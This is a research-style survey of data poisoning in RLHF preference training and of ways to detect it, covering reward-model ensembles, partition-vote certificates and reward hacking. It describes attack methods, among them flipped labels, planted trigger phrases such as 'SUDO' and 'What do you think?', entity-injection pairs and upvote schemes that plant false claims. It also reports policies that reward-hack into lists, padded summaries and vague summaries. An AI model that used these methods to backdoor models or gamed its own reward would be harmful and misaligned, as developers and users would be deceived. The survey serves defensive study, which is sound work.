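# Detecting poisoned reward signals through ensemble disagreement and training anomalies

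## Reward models, poisoned feedback and how detection is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tact or usefulness. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps: collect feedback on a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates the feedback, and train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Someone who corrupts the feedback can therefore steer the finished model without modifying it directly, which researchers call preference poisoning. Two ways to notice it are to compare several reward models and to watch the training run for rewards that rise in unexpected places.

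### From preference pairs to a trained model

The raw material is the preference pair, or comparison: one prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. The label comes from a person or from another AI model. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

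P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and their difference m is the reward margin. Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible. For each pair, this means lowering the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the labelled winner.

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1. The margin is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred response. If the label marks A as preferred, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the margin a little. If somebody has flipped the label, the loss is 1.31 and training reduces the margin. A single flipped label has little effect when many honest labels outweigh it. If honest annotators all agree on a group of similar pairs, and an attacker flips a fraction q of the labels, the best-fitting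 margin is log((1 − q)/q). That is about 2.2 with a tenth of the labels flipped, zero with half flipped, and negative beyond that.

The result of this calculation depends on the share of flipped labels among similar pairs. An attacker targeting one brand or one kind of request only has to outweigh the honest pairs on that subject, and a dataset of a hundred thousand pairs may contain only a few dozen of them. The poison rate, the share of all preference pairs that the attacker controls, can therefore be very small.

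The language model in training is known as the policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write its usual goal as the average reward minus a penalty, λ × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model and λ sets how much drift costs. The penalty keeps the policy close to home. It does nothing to correct a wrong score. Four forms of policy training recur in the research on poisoning:

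- Best-of-N: sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation): make responses more likely when they beat a learned estimate of the expected reward, in steps of limited size.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation): drop the learned estimate and compare each response with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation): train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.

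Sources use the term "best-of-N" differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, uses it only for picking the best answer when the model is used, which leaves the model unchanged, and calls fine-tuning on the best answers "rejection sampling". *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of poisoned preference data, uses "best-of-N" for the fine-tuning method.

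The methods also differ in how poisoned feedback reaches the policy. GRPO often uses rewards from a fixed rule, such as a check that a maths answer is correct, and then needs no preference labels. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave GRPO out of their experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* because they regard it as robust to poisoned preferences. But GRPO can also take its scores from a reward model, as Lambert points out, and poisoned preferences can then affect it. DPO trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs, so there is no separate reward model to examine. One can still compute an implicit score for a response by comparing its probability under the trained policy with its probability under the starting model.

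### Who can poison the data, and what they can change

Many people supply or handle feedback. Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches, and applications that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public.

Annotators are the most obvious potential source of poisoned feedback. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways an attacker could submit false labels: signing up on a crowd-work site, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, opening fake accounts, or planting malware that submits answers from someone else's device. The attacker in this paper can flip a limited number of labels but cannot alter the responses, which the developer has usually fixed beforehand. Some annotation jobs give an attacker more control. Casper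 and colleagues mention one project in which annotators held open-ended conversations with the model, so a malicious annotator could type a chosen phrase and prefer the harmful response every time.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that chatbot users can plant false claims in a model even though they only write prompts and vote on the responses. The user tells the model to flip a coin and give a false statement on heads and a true one on tails, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. Because the false statement comes up about half the time, the user has chances to upvote it and training has room to make it more likely. A few hundred such interactions were enough for the false claims to appear in other contexts, while scores on a general benchmark barely changed. The attack worked with DPO and also with KTO, a related method that learns from single up or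 down votes.

Publishers of open datasets can do more, because they can add whole pairs with responses written for the purpose. Good comparisons are expensive, so developers often download public ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues study this attacker, who has full control over the added text but none over how anyone trains on it. Faults in a public dataset can go unnoticed for a long time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026; a different Wu) reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, had put the wrong response first in nearly half of the examples, and that finding it took months and a manual inspection.

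An attacker who can write prompts, or choose which ones to corrupt, can also plant a trigger, which is a word, phrase or kind of prompt that switches on the hidden behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues use the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games". They swap the preferred and rejected responses on prompts that contain it and leave the other pairs unchanged. This is meant to produce a policy that behaves normally until someone types the phrase, so that tests on ordinary prompts reveal nothing wrong.

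### Disagreement, noise and reward hacking

Plenty of honest data looks suspicious. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Excluding ties and slight preferences, annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Only a minority of these disagreements came from mistakes, and most came from differences in taste or a vague prompt. For a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some people preferred a 53-word response and others a 356-word one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a preference has no correct answer to check it against. This makes poisoned labels hard to identify, since a strange label may come from an attack or from an unusual opinion.

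Random label noise comes from haste, fatigue and slips. Annotators often earn a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to cut corners. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from this noise because an attacker picks the comparisons that matter, while noise affects them at random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward margin of a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with two billion required 33%. The usual quality check, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, barely reflected the damage. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were swapped. The choice of pairs made a large difference even without a malicious goal. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly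 intact.

Asking annotators to double-check may not help much either. In the same study, 50 people chose between responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps.

Reward hacking can happen without an attacker. A policy trained to raise its score will drift towards behaviour that exploits flaws in the reward model, such as padding its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their attack as the deliberate version, in which somebody plants the shortcut. The two can look identical during training, because in both the reward rises and the answers get odder. A detector that catches one therefore has a fair chance of catching the other, but a detection does not establish that anyone meant harm.

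### Two ways of noticing

Inspecting the preference pairs directly catches little when the poison resembles the clean data. A large margin between the reward model's scores for the two responses doesn't show that a pair is clean either, because a model that has learned the poison will score the poisoned response well above the other. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treats the tenth of the data with the smallest average margins as mostly mislabelled and flips those labels. This is a reasonable remedy for noise, but it would miss poison that the model has already learned, since those pairs would have larger margins.

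The first detection idea is to compare the scores of reward models that were not trained on the same poisoned data. A developer divides the data into disjoint splits, which share no examples, and trains one reward model on each. Each poisoned pair then affects only one model. If the poisoned pairs are confined to a few splits, the models trained on the other splits should give the attacker's preferred response a lower score. Varying only the models' random initialization would not achieve this, because every model would train on the same poisoned pairs.

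The second idea is to monitor the training run. Poison that works must eventually show up as reward, usually for something narrow such as a product name or a turn of phrase. Total reward is a poor signal because it can rise without the responses improving. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu used reward models trained with various shares of swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The scores from every model rose as the number of candidates grew, even when half of the model's training labels had been swapped, but the responses that model picked scored no better under a clean reward model. An observer therefore has to check which content the gains are tied to, or use a second measure that the policy is not being trained to raise.

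### Measuring disagreement

The split measures how much reward models disagree on a comparison between responses A and B. Each model votes for the response it scores higher. If v out of k models vote for A, the split is the smaller of v and k − v, divided by k. It ranges from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they divide evenly. A vote depends only on the sign of the margin between the two scores, so votes from models with very different scoring scales can be counted together. However, this also means that a tiny margin counts as much as a large one.

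For a single response, the models have no pair to vote on, so the natural measure of disagreement is the spread of their scores, usually the standard deviation. Raw scores are unsuitable for this because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't affect the result. If one model scores a pair at 2 and 1 and another scores it at 12 and 11, they fit the labels equally well, but their raw scores are ten points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each model's overall average does not remove it. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

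For models that are already trained, the simple fix is to use margins. A model's margin is its score for the response minus its score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Disagreement is then the spread of the margins across models. The models may still score on different scales, and dividing each model's margins by their typical size on a common set of prompts corrects for this.

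### Measuring a detector

Votes and spreads produce a number for each item, and a detector flags the items above some threshold. The detection rate, D, is the share of poisoned items it flags. The false positive rate, F, is the share of clean items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC also works for other pairs of groups, and Zhang and colleagues use it to test whether reward models can distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. In their test, a model that predicts a range of scores for each response had an AUROC 0.16 higher than the standard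 kind.

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, and it is what matters to the person who has to read through the flags. It depends on the poison rate, p. Out of all the items, the detector correctly flags a share pD and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)F, which gives, by Bayes' rule:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When poison is rare, 1 − p is close to one, so most flags are false once F exceeds roughly p × D. Even a detector that finds every poisoned item needs a false positive rate below about p for most of its flags to be right. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it depends on how the detector scores a poisoned item against a clean one, regardless of how many of each there are. The value of p is the share of poison among the items the detector screens, so it changes when those items are annotators or data sources instead of single pairs.

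Where people honestly differ, reward models trained on different people's answers may differ too, so a detector based on disagreement will tend to flag contested pairs first, even when they are not poisoned. A developer who deletes everything it flags may remove a good deal of minority opinion along with the poisoned data.

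## Twenty models trained on disjoint slices of preference data

When models that share no training examples vote on an answer, a developer can prove that a small number of poisoned examples could not have changed the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed the proof for image classifiers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended it to language models and tested it on preference data split into 20 disjoint parts. The system is meant to block poison rather than find it, but its vote counts show how much models disagree when they train on separate parts of the same clean data.

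### From a hash to a certificate

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) assigns each training example to a split with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number. Dividing that number by 20 and keeping the remainder, for example, gives 20 splits. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values as the number. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If it used the example's position in the file, an attacker could insert one line at the top and push every other example into a different split. The developer trains one model on each split and returns the answer that gets the most votes from the models.

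If an attacker adds one poisoned example, it lands in a single split, so the other models train on the same data as before. They also cast the same votes as long as training is repeatable, which Levine and Feizi ensured by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. Only one model can therefore change its vote. The proof makes no assumption about how that model behaves, so it holds even if a single bad example corrupts the model completely. The same reasoning applies if the attacker removes an example.

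A changed vote does the most damage when it moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After k changed votes the lead has shrunk by at most 2k, so an answer that led by at least 2k + 1 votes still wins. The certificate is this proof that the output cannot change unless the attacker makes more than k changes to the training data.

If 20 models vote 15 to 5, four changes leave the count at 11 to 9 at worst, and the answer stays the same. A fifth change could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to whichever answer comes first in a fixed order, so their theorem certifies the answer against a fifth change only if that answer would win the tie. Even if the vote is unanimous, a tenth change could produce a tie. The number of changes the theorem can certify against is therefore at most half the number of models, however large the dataset.

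A flipped label can count as two of these changes, because Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, and altering an example deletes the old version and inserts a new one. If the hash includes the label, the new version may land in a different split, so one model loses an example, another gains one, and two votes can change. Their variant for label flips sorts the examples without using the labels and deals them out to the splits in that order, so a flip affects only one split. Preference data often records the label only by storing the preferred response first, so a developer would have to put the two responses in a neutral order, such as alphabetical, before hashing them.

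Assuming that one poisoned example can change a model's vote is very cautious. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, then uses those counts to find the fewest flips that could change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten splits certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips for the median image than 1,000 splits certified under the older assumption. The exact calculation treats the networks as infinitely wide, so it does not apply directly to language models.

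### Voting on text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Ghitu and Wicker hold a vote for every token. Each model picks a next token based on the prompt and the text so far, and the token with the most votes is added to the text. If an attacker changes an early token, the models receive different text from then on and the guarantees for later tokens no longer hold, so a passage is only as well protected as its least protected token.

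Votes also scatter when models generate text, because several tokens are often acceptable. Under plain voting, a vote for a minor candidate adds nothing to the leader's margin. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) recovers this information with a second round, in which every model chooses between the two front-runners according to the scores it gave them. If three of seven image models vote for "cat", two for "dog" and two for other animals, changing one vote is enough to put "dog" ahead. But if the two remaining models both score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off five to two, and the attacker must change two votes to reverse the result. The attacker could also interfere with the first round, either to keep the leader out of the run-off or to promote an opponent more likely to beat it. The certificate accounts for these attacks too, and is based on whichever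 requires the least poisoning.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees for text. Stability means that no token changes. This matters for a chemical quantity or a bank transfer, but it is stricter than necessary for most prose, where "You should clean" and "To clean" are equally harmless openings. Validity allows harmless rewording but means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful continuation, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

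Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), finds the smallest number of changed votes that would put the harmful token in first place. The attacker's best strategy is to move votes to the target one at a time, always taking from whichever other token has the most. If 20 models vote 8, 7 and 5 for three harmless tokens, a single change can alter the winner, so the vote has no stability guarantee. A harmful token with no votes would still need six changes to win. In the 15 to 5 example it would need eight.

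### Results on the helpful-harmless data

For their main preference experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which has roughly 160,000 training pairs. They divided the data into 20 splits and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each. They did this for three small models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. The table shows the share of test prompts for which they could certify the first token of the answer against k changes to the data.

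| Model | Guarantee for the first token | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
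| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 91.8% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |

The run-off makes a large difference at every level. Under the plain vote, k = 9 requires all 20 models to agree, since even 19 votes to 1 is a lead of only 18. The figures in that column therefore show that all 20 models chose the same first token on nearly half of the prompts for OLMo-1B and on a tenth for Gemma2-2B.

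The certified passages are much shorter than a full answer. With a plain vote, the certified stable passage averaged about six tokens for one change to the data (k = 1) and half a token or less for nine (k = 9). The run-off extended these averages to about eight tokens and about one. The validity guarantees covered more tokens. To test validity, Ghitu and Wicker treated the less safe reply in each pair as the harmful text and assumed that the model had already written that reply's opening words. They could rule out the continuation for an average of 20 to 25 tokens at k = 1 and eight or nine at k = 9.

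They also computed a collective certificate for batches of 100 prompts. It relies on the attacker having to use one poisoned dataset against every prompt in the batch, even though the most useful splits to corrupt differ from prompt to prompt. This raised first-token validity at k = 9 to between 93% and 99%. Those figures call for some caution because the printed formula lets the attacker use only the splits that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof describes the reverse.

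Nine changes are about 0.006% of the dataset, or one pair in 18,000. If an attacker alters existing pairs, each alteration can count as a deletion and an insertion, so nine changes cover only four altered pairs, unless the assignment to splits ignores whatever the attacker altered. An attacker who scattered poisoned pairs at random would need only about fifteen, on average, to reach more than half of the 20 splits. The proof offers no protection beyond that point, even though fifteen bad pairs would be unlikely to have much effect in practice.

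A high certificate is also not evidence that a model is good. Twenty copies of the starting model that had learned nothing from their splits would agree perfectly and receive the maximum guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker saw a mild version of this effect, in which later phrases in an answer were sometimes easier to certify than earlier ones. They traced it to models falling back on stock refusals and add that small splits make it stronger.

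### A much larger attack

Ghitu and Wicker tested the ensemble against a realistic attack taken from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The attacker wants the model to mention a particular entity (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). The attacker takes an ordinary preference pair, has another language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) work the entity smoothly into the preferred response, and leaves the rejected response unchanged. The attacker then adds "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt as a trigger. Training on these pairs rewards the model for mentioning the entity when the trigger is present.

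Fu and colleagues built between 13,000 and 15,000 such pairs for each entity and poisoned 3% of the helpful-harmless data. They measured attack success as the rate at which the poisoned model names the entity after the trigger, minus the rate for a clean model. Averaged over the four entities, attack success ranged from under 1% to 82% across 21 models, and larger models were not consistently safer. When they varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5%, the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the poison rate. For Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the entity, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the mention rate by about four.

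PoisonBench also includes an attack that swaps the preferred and rejected responses on triggered prompts to make the model less helpful or less truthful. Ghitu and Wicker tested the entity attack instead, raising the poison rate to about 10%.

The ensemble had a lower attack success rate than a single model trained on all the data in all 24 combinations of model, entity and temperature, and its rate never exceeded 5.73%. (Temperature controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most likely one.) With OLMo-1B, Tesla as the entity and a temperature of 0.8, attack success fell from 48.9% for the single model to 5.73% for the ensemble. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration at the same temperature, it fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. In some cases the single model's rate was already low, such as 1.3% for Gemma2-2B and immigration at a temperature of 0.25.

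### Why voting still helped

The certificate cannot explain these results. Poisoning ten percent of the data means poisoning about 16,000 pairs, roughly 1,800 times the largest budget in the certification experiment. With those pairs spread at random, each split contains around 800 of them, so every ensemble member trains on data with about the same poison rate as the single model's. Ghitu and Wicker suggest that practical attacks are much weaker than the worst case in the proof, but they do not isolate a cause.

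One possible explanation is that each model sees fewer poisoned examples. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained voting ensembles on 1.3 million small images. They poisoned some images by adding a black square as a trigger and changing the label to a target class. When a one-pixel square appeared on 0.3% of the images, the attack succeeded 81% of the time against a single model and 2% of the time against 16 voting models. They call the mechanism "poisoning overfitting". A model with few poisoned examples memorizes them without learning the general rule that connects the trigger to the target, so attack success falls as the dataset shrinks, even at a constant poison rate.

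A bigger trigger largely removed the benefit of voting. With a 16-by-16-pixel square on only 32 images, voting with 16 models still cut attack success from 70% to 23%, but with the same square on 0.1% of the images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without voting. Wang and Feizi point out that there is no reason to expect an ensemble to help when attack success depends only on the share of poisoned data, because each split keeps the same share.

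The choice of trigger may matter as much for text as for images. Fu and colleagues found that the everyday question "What do you think?" was a fairly weak trigger. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, its attack success was 5.6%, compared with 96.6% for the out-of-place word "SUDO". Ghitu and Wicker tested their ensemble only with the everyday question. A word that a model can learn from a few hundred examples might get past the vote as easily as the large black square did, but this is a conjecture from image experiments.

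To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker also trained each ensemble member for only 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. Each member made about as many passes through its own data as the single model did, but its weights were updated far fewer times. The listed settings include a 100-step warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from zero. If this applied to the members too, it took up 40% of their training, against 2% for the single model. A member whose weights barely changed would have learned little from either the poisoned or the clean pairs.

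Training details can have effects this large. In PoisonBench, poisoning 3% of the data gave OLMo-1B an attack success of 35.6% for immigration. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% and got at most 15.7% from their single OLMo-1B model. But for Tesla they got 34.2% or more, compared with 0.8% in PoisonBench.

Voting could also suppress the attack without splitting the data. Suppose each of 20 equally poisoned models has a 30% chance of writing "Tesla" next, and all of them would otherwise write the same ordinary word. If they sample independently, "Tesla" wins an outright majority less than 2% of the time, because voting filters out anything that each model does only occasionally. The results fit this explanation. Attack success against the single model was higher at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.25 for all twelve pairings of model and entity, which suggests that many mentions began with a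 token that was not the model's first choice.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is a model trained on a single split for 250 steps, without a vote. If it rarely mentioned the entity, the small split or the short training would explain the result. The other is the fully trained single model, voting among 20 candidates it samples for each token. Ghitu and Wicker report neither control in the main text or appendix. Wang and Feizi's attack tests likewise compare whole ensembles with a model trained on all the data. So the experiments support a claim about small splits, short training and voting combined, but how much each contributes is conjecture.

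### From a narrow vote to a flag

The 20 models in this system are policies, not reward models, and the ensemble gives no warning when they disagree. It outputs the winning token the same way whether the vote was unanimous or close. A developer whose training data contained 16,000 poisoned pairs would see fewer mentions of Tesla and have no reason to inspect the data.

However, the vote counts could serve as a warning. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant that prepares a bank transfer. Its interface colours each part of the instruction by how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter that part, and marks poorly protected details in red so the user can check them. A similar rule for preference-trained models might flag any answer whose first token wins by two votes or fewer, which are exactly the answers the plain vote cannot certify at k = 1.

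On clean data, such a rule would falsely flag 5.4% of prompts for OLMo-1B, 13.7% for Gemma2-2B and 8.2% for Qwen1.5-4B. Many of these votes are probably close because there are two equally good ways to begin a sentence. These rates are high for detecting a rare event. If one prompt in a thousand activated a hidden behaviour and the rule caught every case, fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be correct with OLMo-1B, and the share would be even lower with the other two models.

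The rule would also miss poisoning confined to one split, which is the kind that splitting handles best. Only one model disagrees in that case, and a 19 to 1 vote is not close. To catch it, the developer would have to flag every vote that is not unanimous. On clean data, that means flagging 54% of prompts for OLMo-1B, 77% for Qwen1.5-4B and 90% for Gemma2-2B. If the poison reaches every split and all 20 models learn the attacker's association, they agree with one another and no flag appears.

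Ghitu and Wicker do not report the vote counts on triggered prompts, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from the published results. The entity rarely won in their attack test, but it might have lost by 12 votes to 8, which would stand out, or received no votes. It would also be useful to know which models dissented. If the same model dissented whenever the conversation turned to cars, that would point the developer to that model's split, whereas a lone dissenter that changed from prompt to prompt would look like noise.

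A more drastic response to disagreement is to withhold the answer. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline a method that accepts a complete response only when the models sufficiently agree on it, and otherwise abstains. They also argue that a guarantee measured in examples does not fit an attacker who controls an entire data source, which is a reason to split the data by source instead of by hash.

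### What the splits cost

Each of the 20 models trains on about 8,000 preference pairs instead of 160,000, which leaves very little data on narrow subjects. If the full dataset contains 40 comparisons about a certain medicine, each model trains on about two of them.

Splitting training data among more models can greatly reduce accuracy. On the image classification benchmark CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's ensemble was right 70% of the time with 50 splits, 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000. When the models shared visual features learned beforehand from all the images without their labels, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89% over the same range. Starting from a pre-trained language model may help preference training in a similar way, although any poison in that model would reach every member of the ensemble. It is unclear whether this would help enough, since Ghitu and Wicker do not report how helpful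 or harmless their ensemble's answers were.

They do report accuracy for a different task, in which a model learns from worked examples to call the right software tool. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 splits of 100. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training. For the median test case, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool chosen. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised training of this kind is more secure than DPO, but models have much less room to disagree when choosing from 150 tools than when writing a reply. They give no accuracy for one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is also unknown here.

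Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this trade-off limits every defence, not just voting. They conjecture that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. They prove this only in particular cases. If it holds generally, a developer can gain more protection by collecting more data or using models that learn from fewer examples, but a better voting rule would add only limited protection.

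Training the ensemble need not take more computation than training one model, because the splits together contain the same data. But running 20 models takes about 20 times as much computation as running one, because every model must give an answer for each token. With 500 splits on a single graphics processor, one tool call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried adapting only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the rest of the computation. This made the ensemble almost six times faster, but its accuracy dropped to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

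Wang and Feizi reduced the computation needed for image models by making each member narrower, which is possible only when training from scratch, not when starting from an existing language model. Narang and colleagues train a single student model on new responses written by the ensemble. In their tests, the student kept most of the ensemble's resistance to unwanted behaviour and took only as much computation to run as one model. But a single model provides no votes to compare, so a developer who wanted to use disagreement as a warning would have to keep the original models.

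## Reward-model ensembles and the errors all members share

Disagreement between models can reveal an error only if some of the models lack it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., December 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking, and found that all the members often share the same error. The study involved no poisoning, so these errors arose from ordinary training, but the reasons the ensembles missed them also apply to errors planted by an attacker.

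### Two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues varied both the pretraining of the underlying language model and the fine-tuning that turns it into a reward model. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

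The members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble all start from the same pretrained model, while those of a pretraining-seed ensemble each start from a different one. Both kinds of ensemble had five members, all trained on the same task data, so neither can replace an ensemble trained on the disjoint splits that the voting certificate depends on.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preference pairs, and those for the third on examples labelled by whether one text follows from another. To combine the five scores, the team tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when members disagree. The team evaluated the results with two outside models, a larger T5 reward model trained on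 the same data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data.

### Similar test scores, different choices

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out test data but often disagreed when picking the best of many candidates. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of the Reddit pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time.

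The scores also diverged. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. The summary that a model picked out of 64 scored 2.88 according to that model, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 according to models from other runs. The apparent improvement therefore shrank to almost nine-tenths of its size when scored by models from the same run, and to only about three-quarters when scored by models from other runs.

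Reinforcement learning widened these gaps. Every 2,000 training steps, the team sampled summaries from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. Because disagreement rises even in a run with no poisoning, an alarm threshold set on ordinary data would flag more and more clean responses.

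### How much the ensembles helped

When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries of a Reddit post, a single model's choice beat a summary from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the members' scores raised this to 87.3% for a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 90.0% for a pretraining-seed ensemble. The combining rule mattered less, with all four rules giving between 88.3% and 90.0% for the pretraining-seed ensemble.

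Reward hacking was easiest to see in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table shows the larger T5 model's average score for the dialogue policies as the KL penalty weakened.

| Reward used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning-seed ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining-seed ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

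The single model's policy got worse as soon as the penalty loosened. The pretraining-seed ensemble delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but did not prevent it. At λ = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning-seed ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining-seed ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. PaLM 2 found more reward hacking than the T5 judge did, probably because the T5 judge had learned some of the same errors from the same data.

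### Five flaws that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training. They compared policies trained against each member of a pretraining-seed ensemble with a policy trained against the mean of all five, and found five habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

- Dialogue replies turned into lists. About half of the replies had this format after training, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
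- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became very short.
- News summaries left out numbers.

A short, vague summary contains little that could be false, so a reward for factual accuracy favours it even though it tells the reader less. The Reddit summaries grew longer because people had slightly preferred longer ones in the data, and training exaggerated that preference. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Something other than their frequency in the labels must have favoured them.

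The evidence that the members agreed is mostly indirect. The team measured what the policies wrote, but did not report how much the members' scores varied on the flawed outputs. They print one example, a long reply that fails to answer the question and that all the members scored highly. The evidence is weakest for lists, since only three of the five members pushed their policies towards writing them. The other two may have scored lists lower, in which case the disagreement would have been a useful warning, or their policies may never have happened to produce lists.

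### What this means for finding poison

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the blind spot with a little algebra. Suppose that each of k reward models makes an error with two independent parts, one common to all the models and one of its own. Write V for the variance of the common part and W for the variance of each model's own part. Then:

variance of the error in the mean score = V + W/k

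expected disagreement = W × (k − 1)/k

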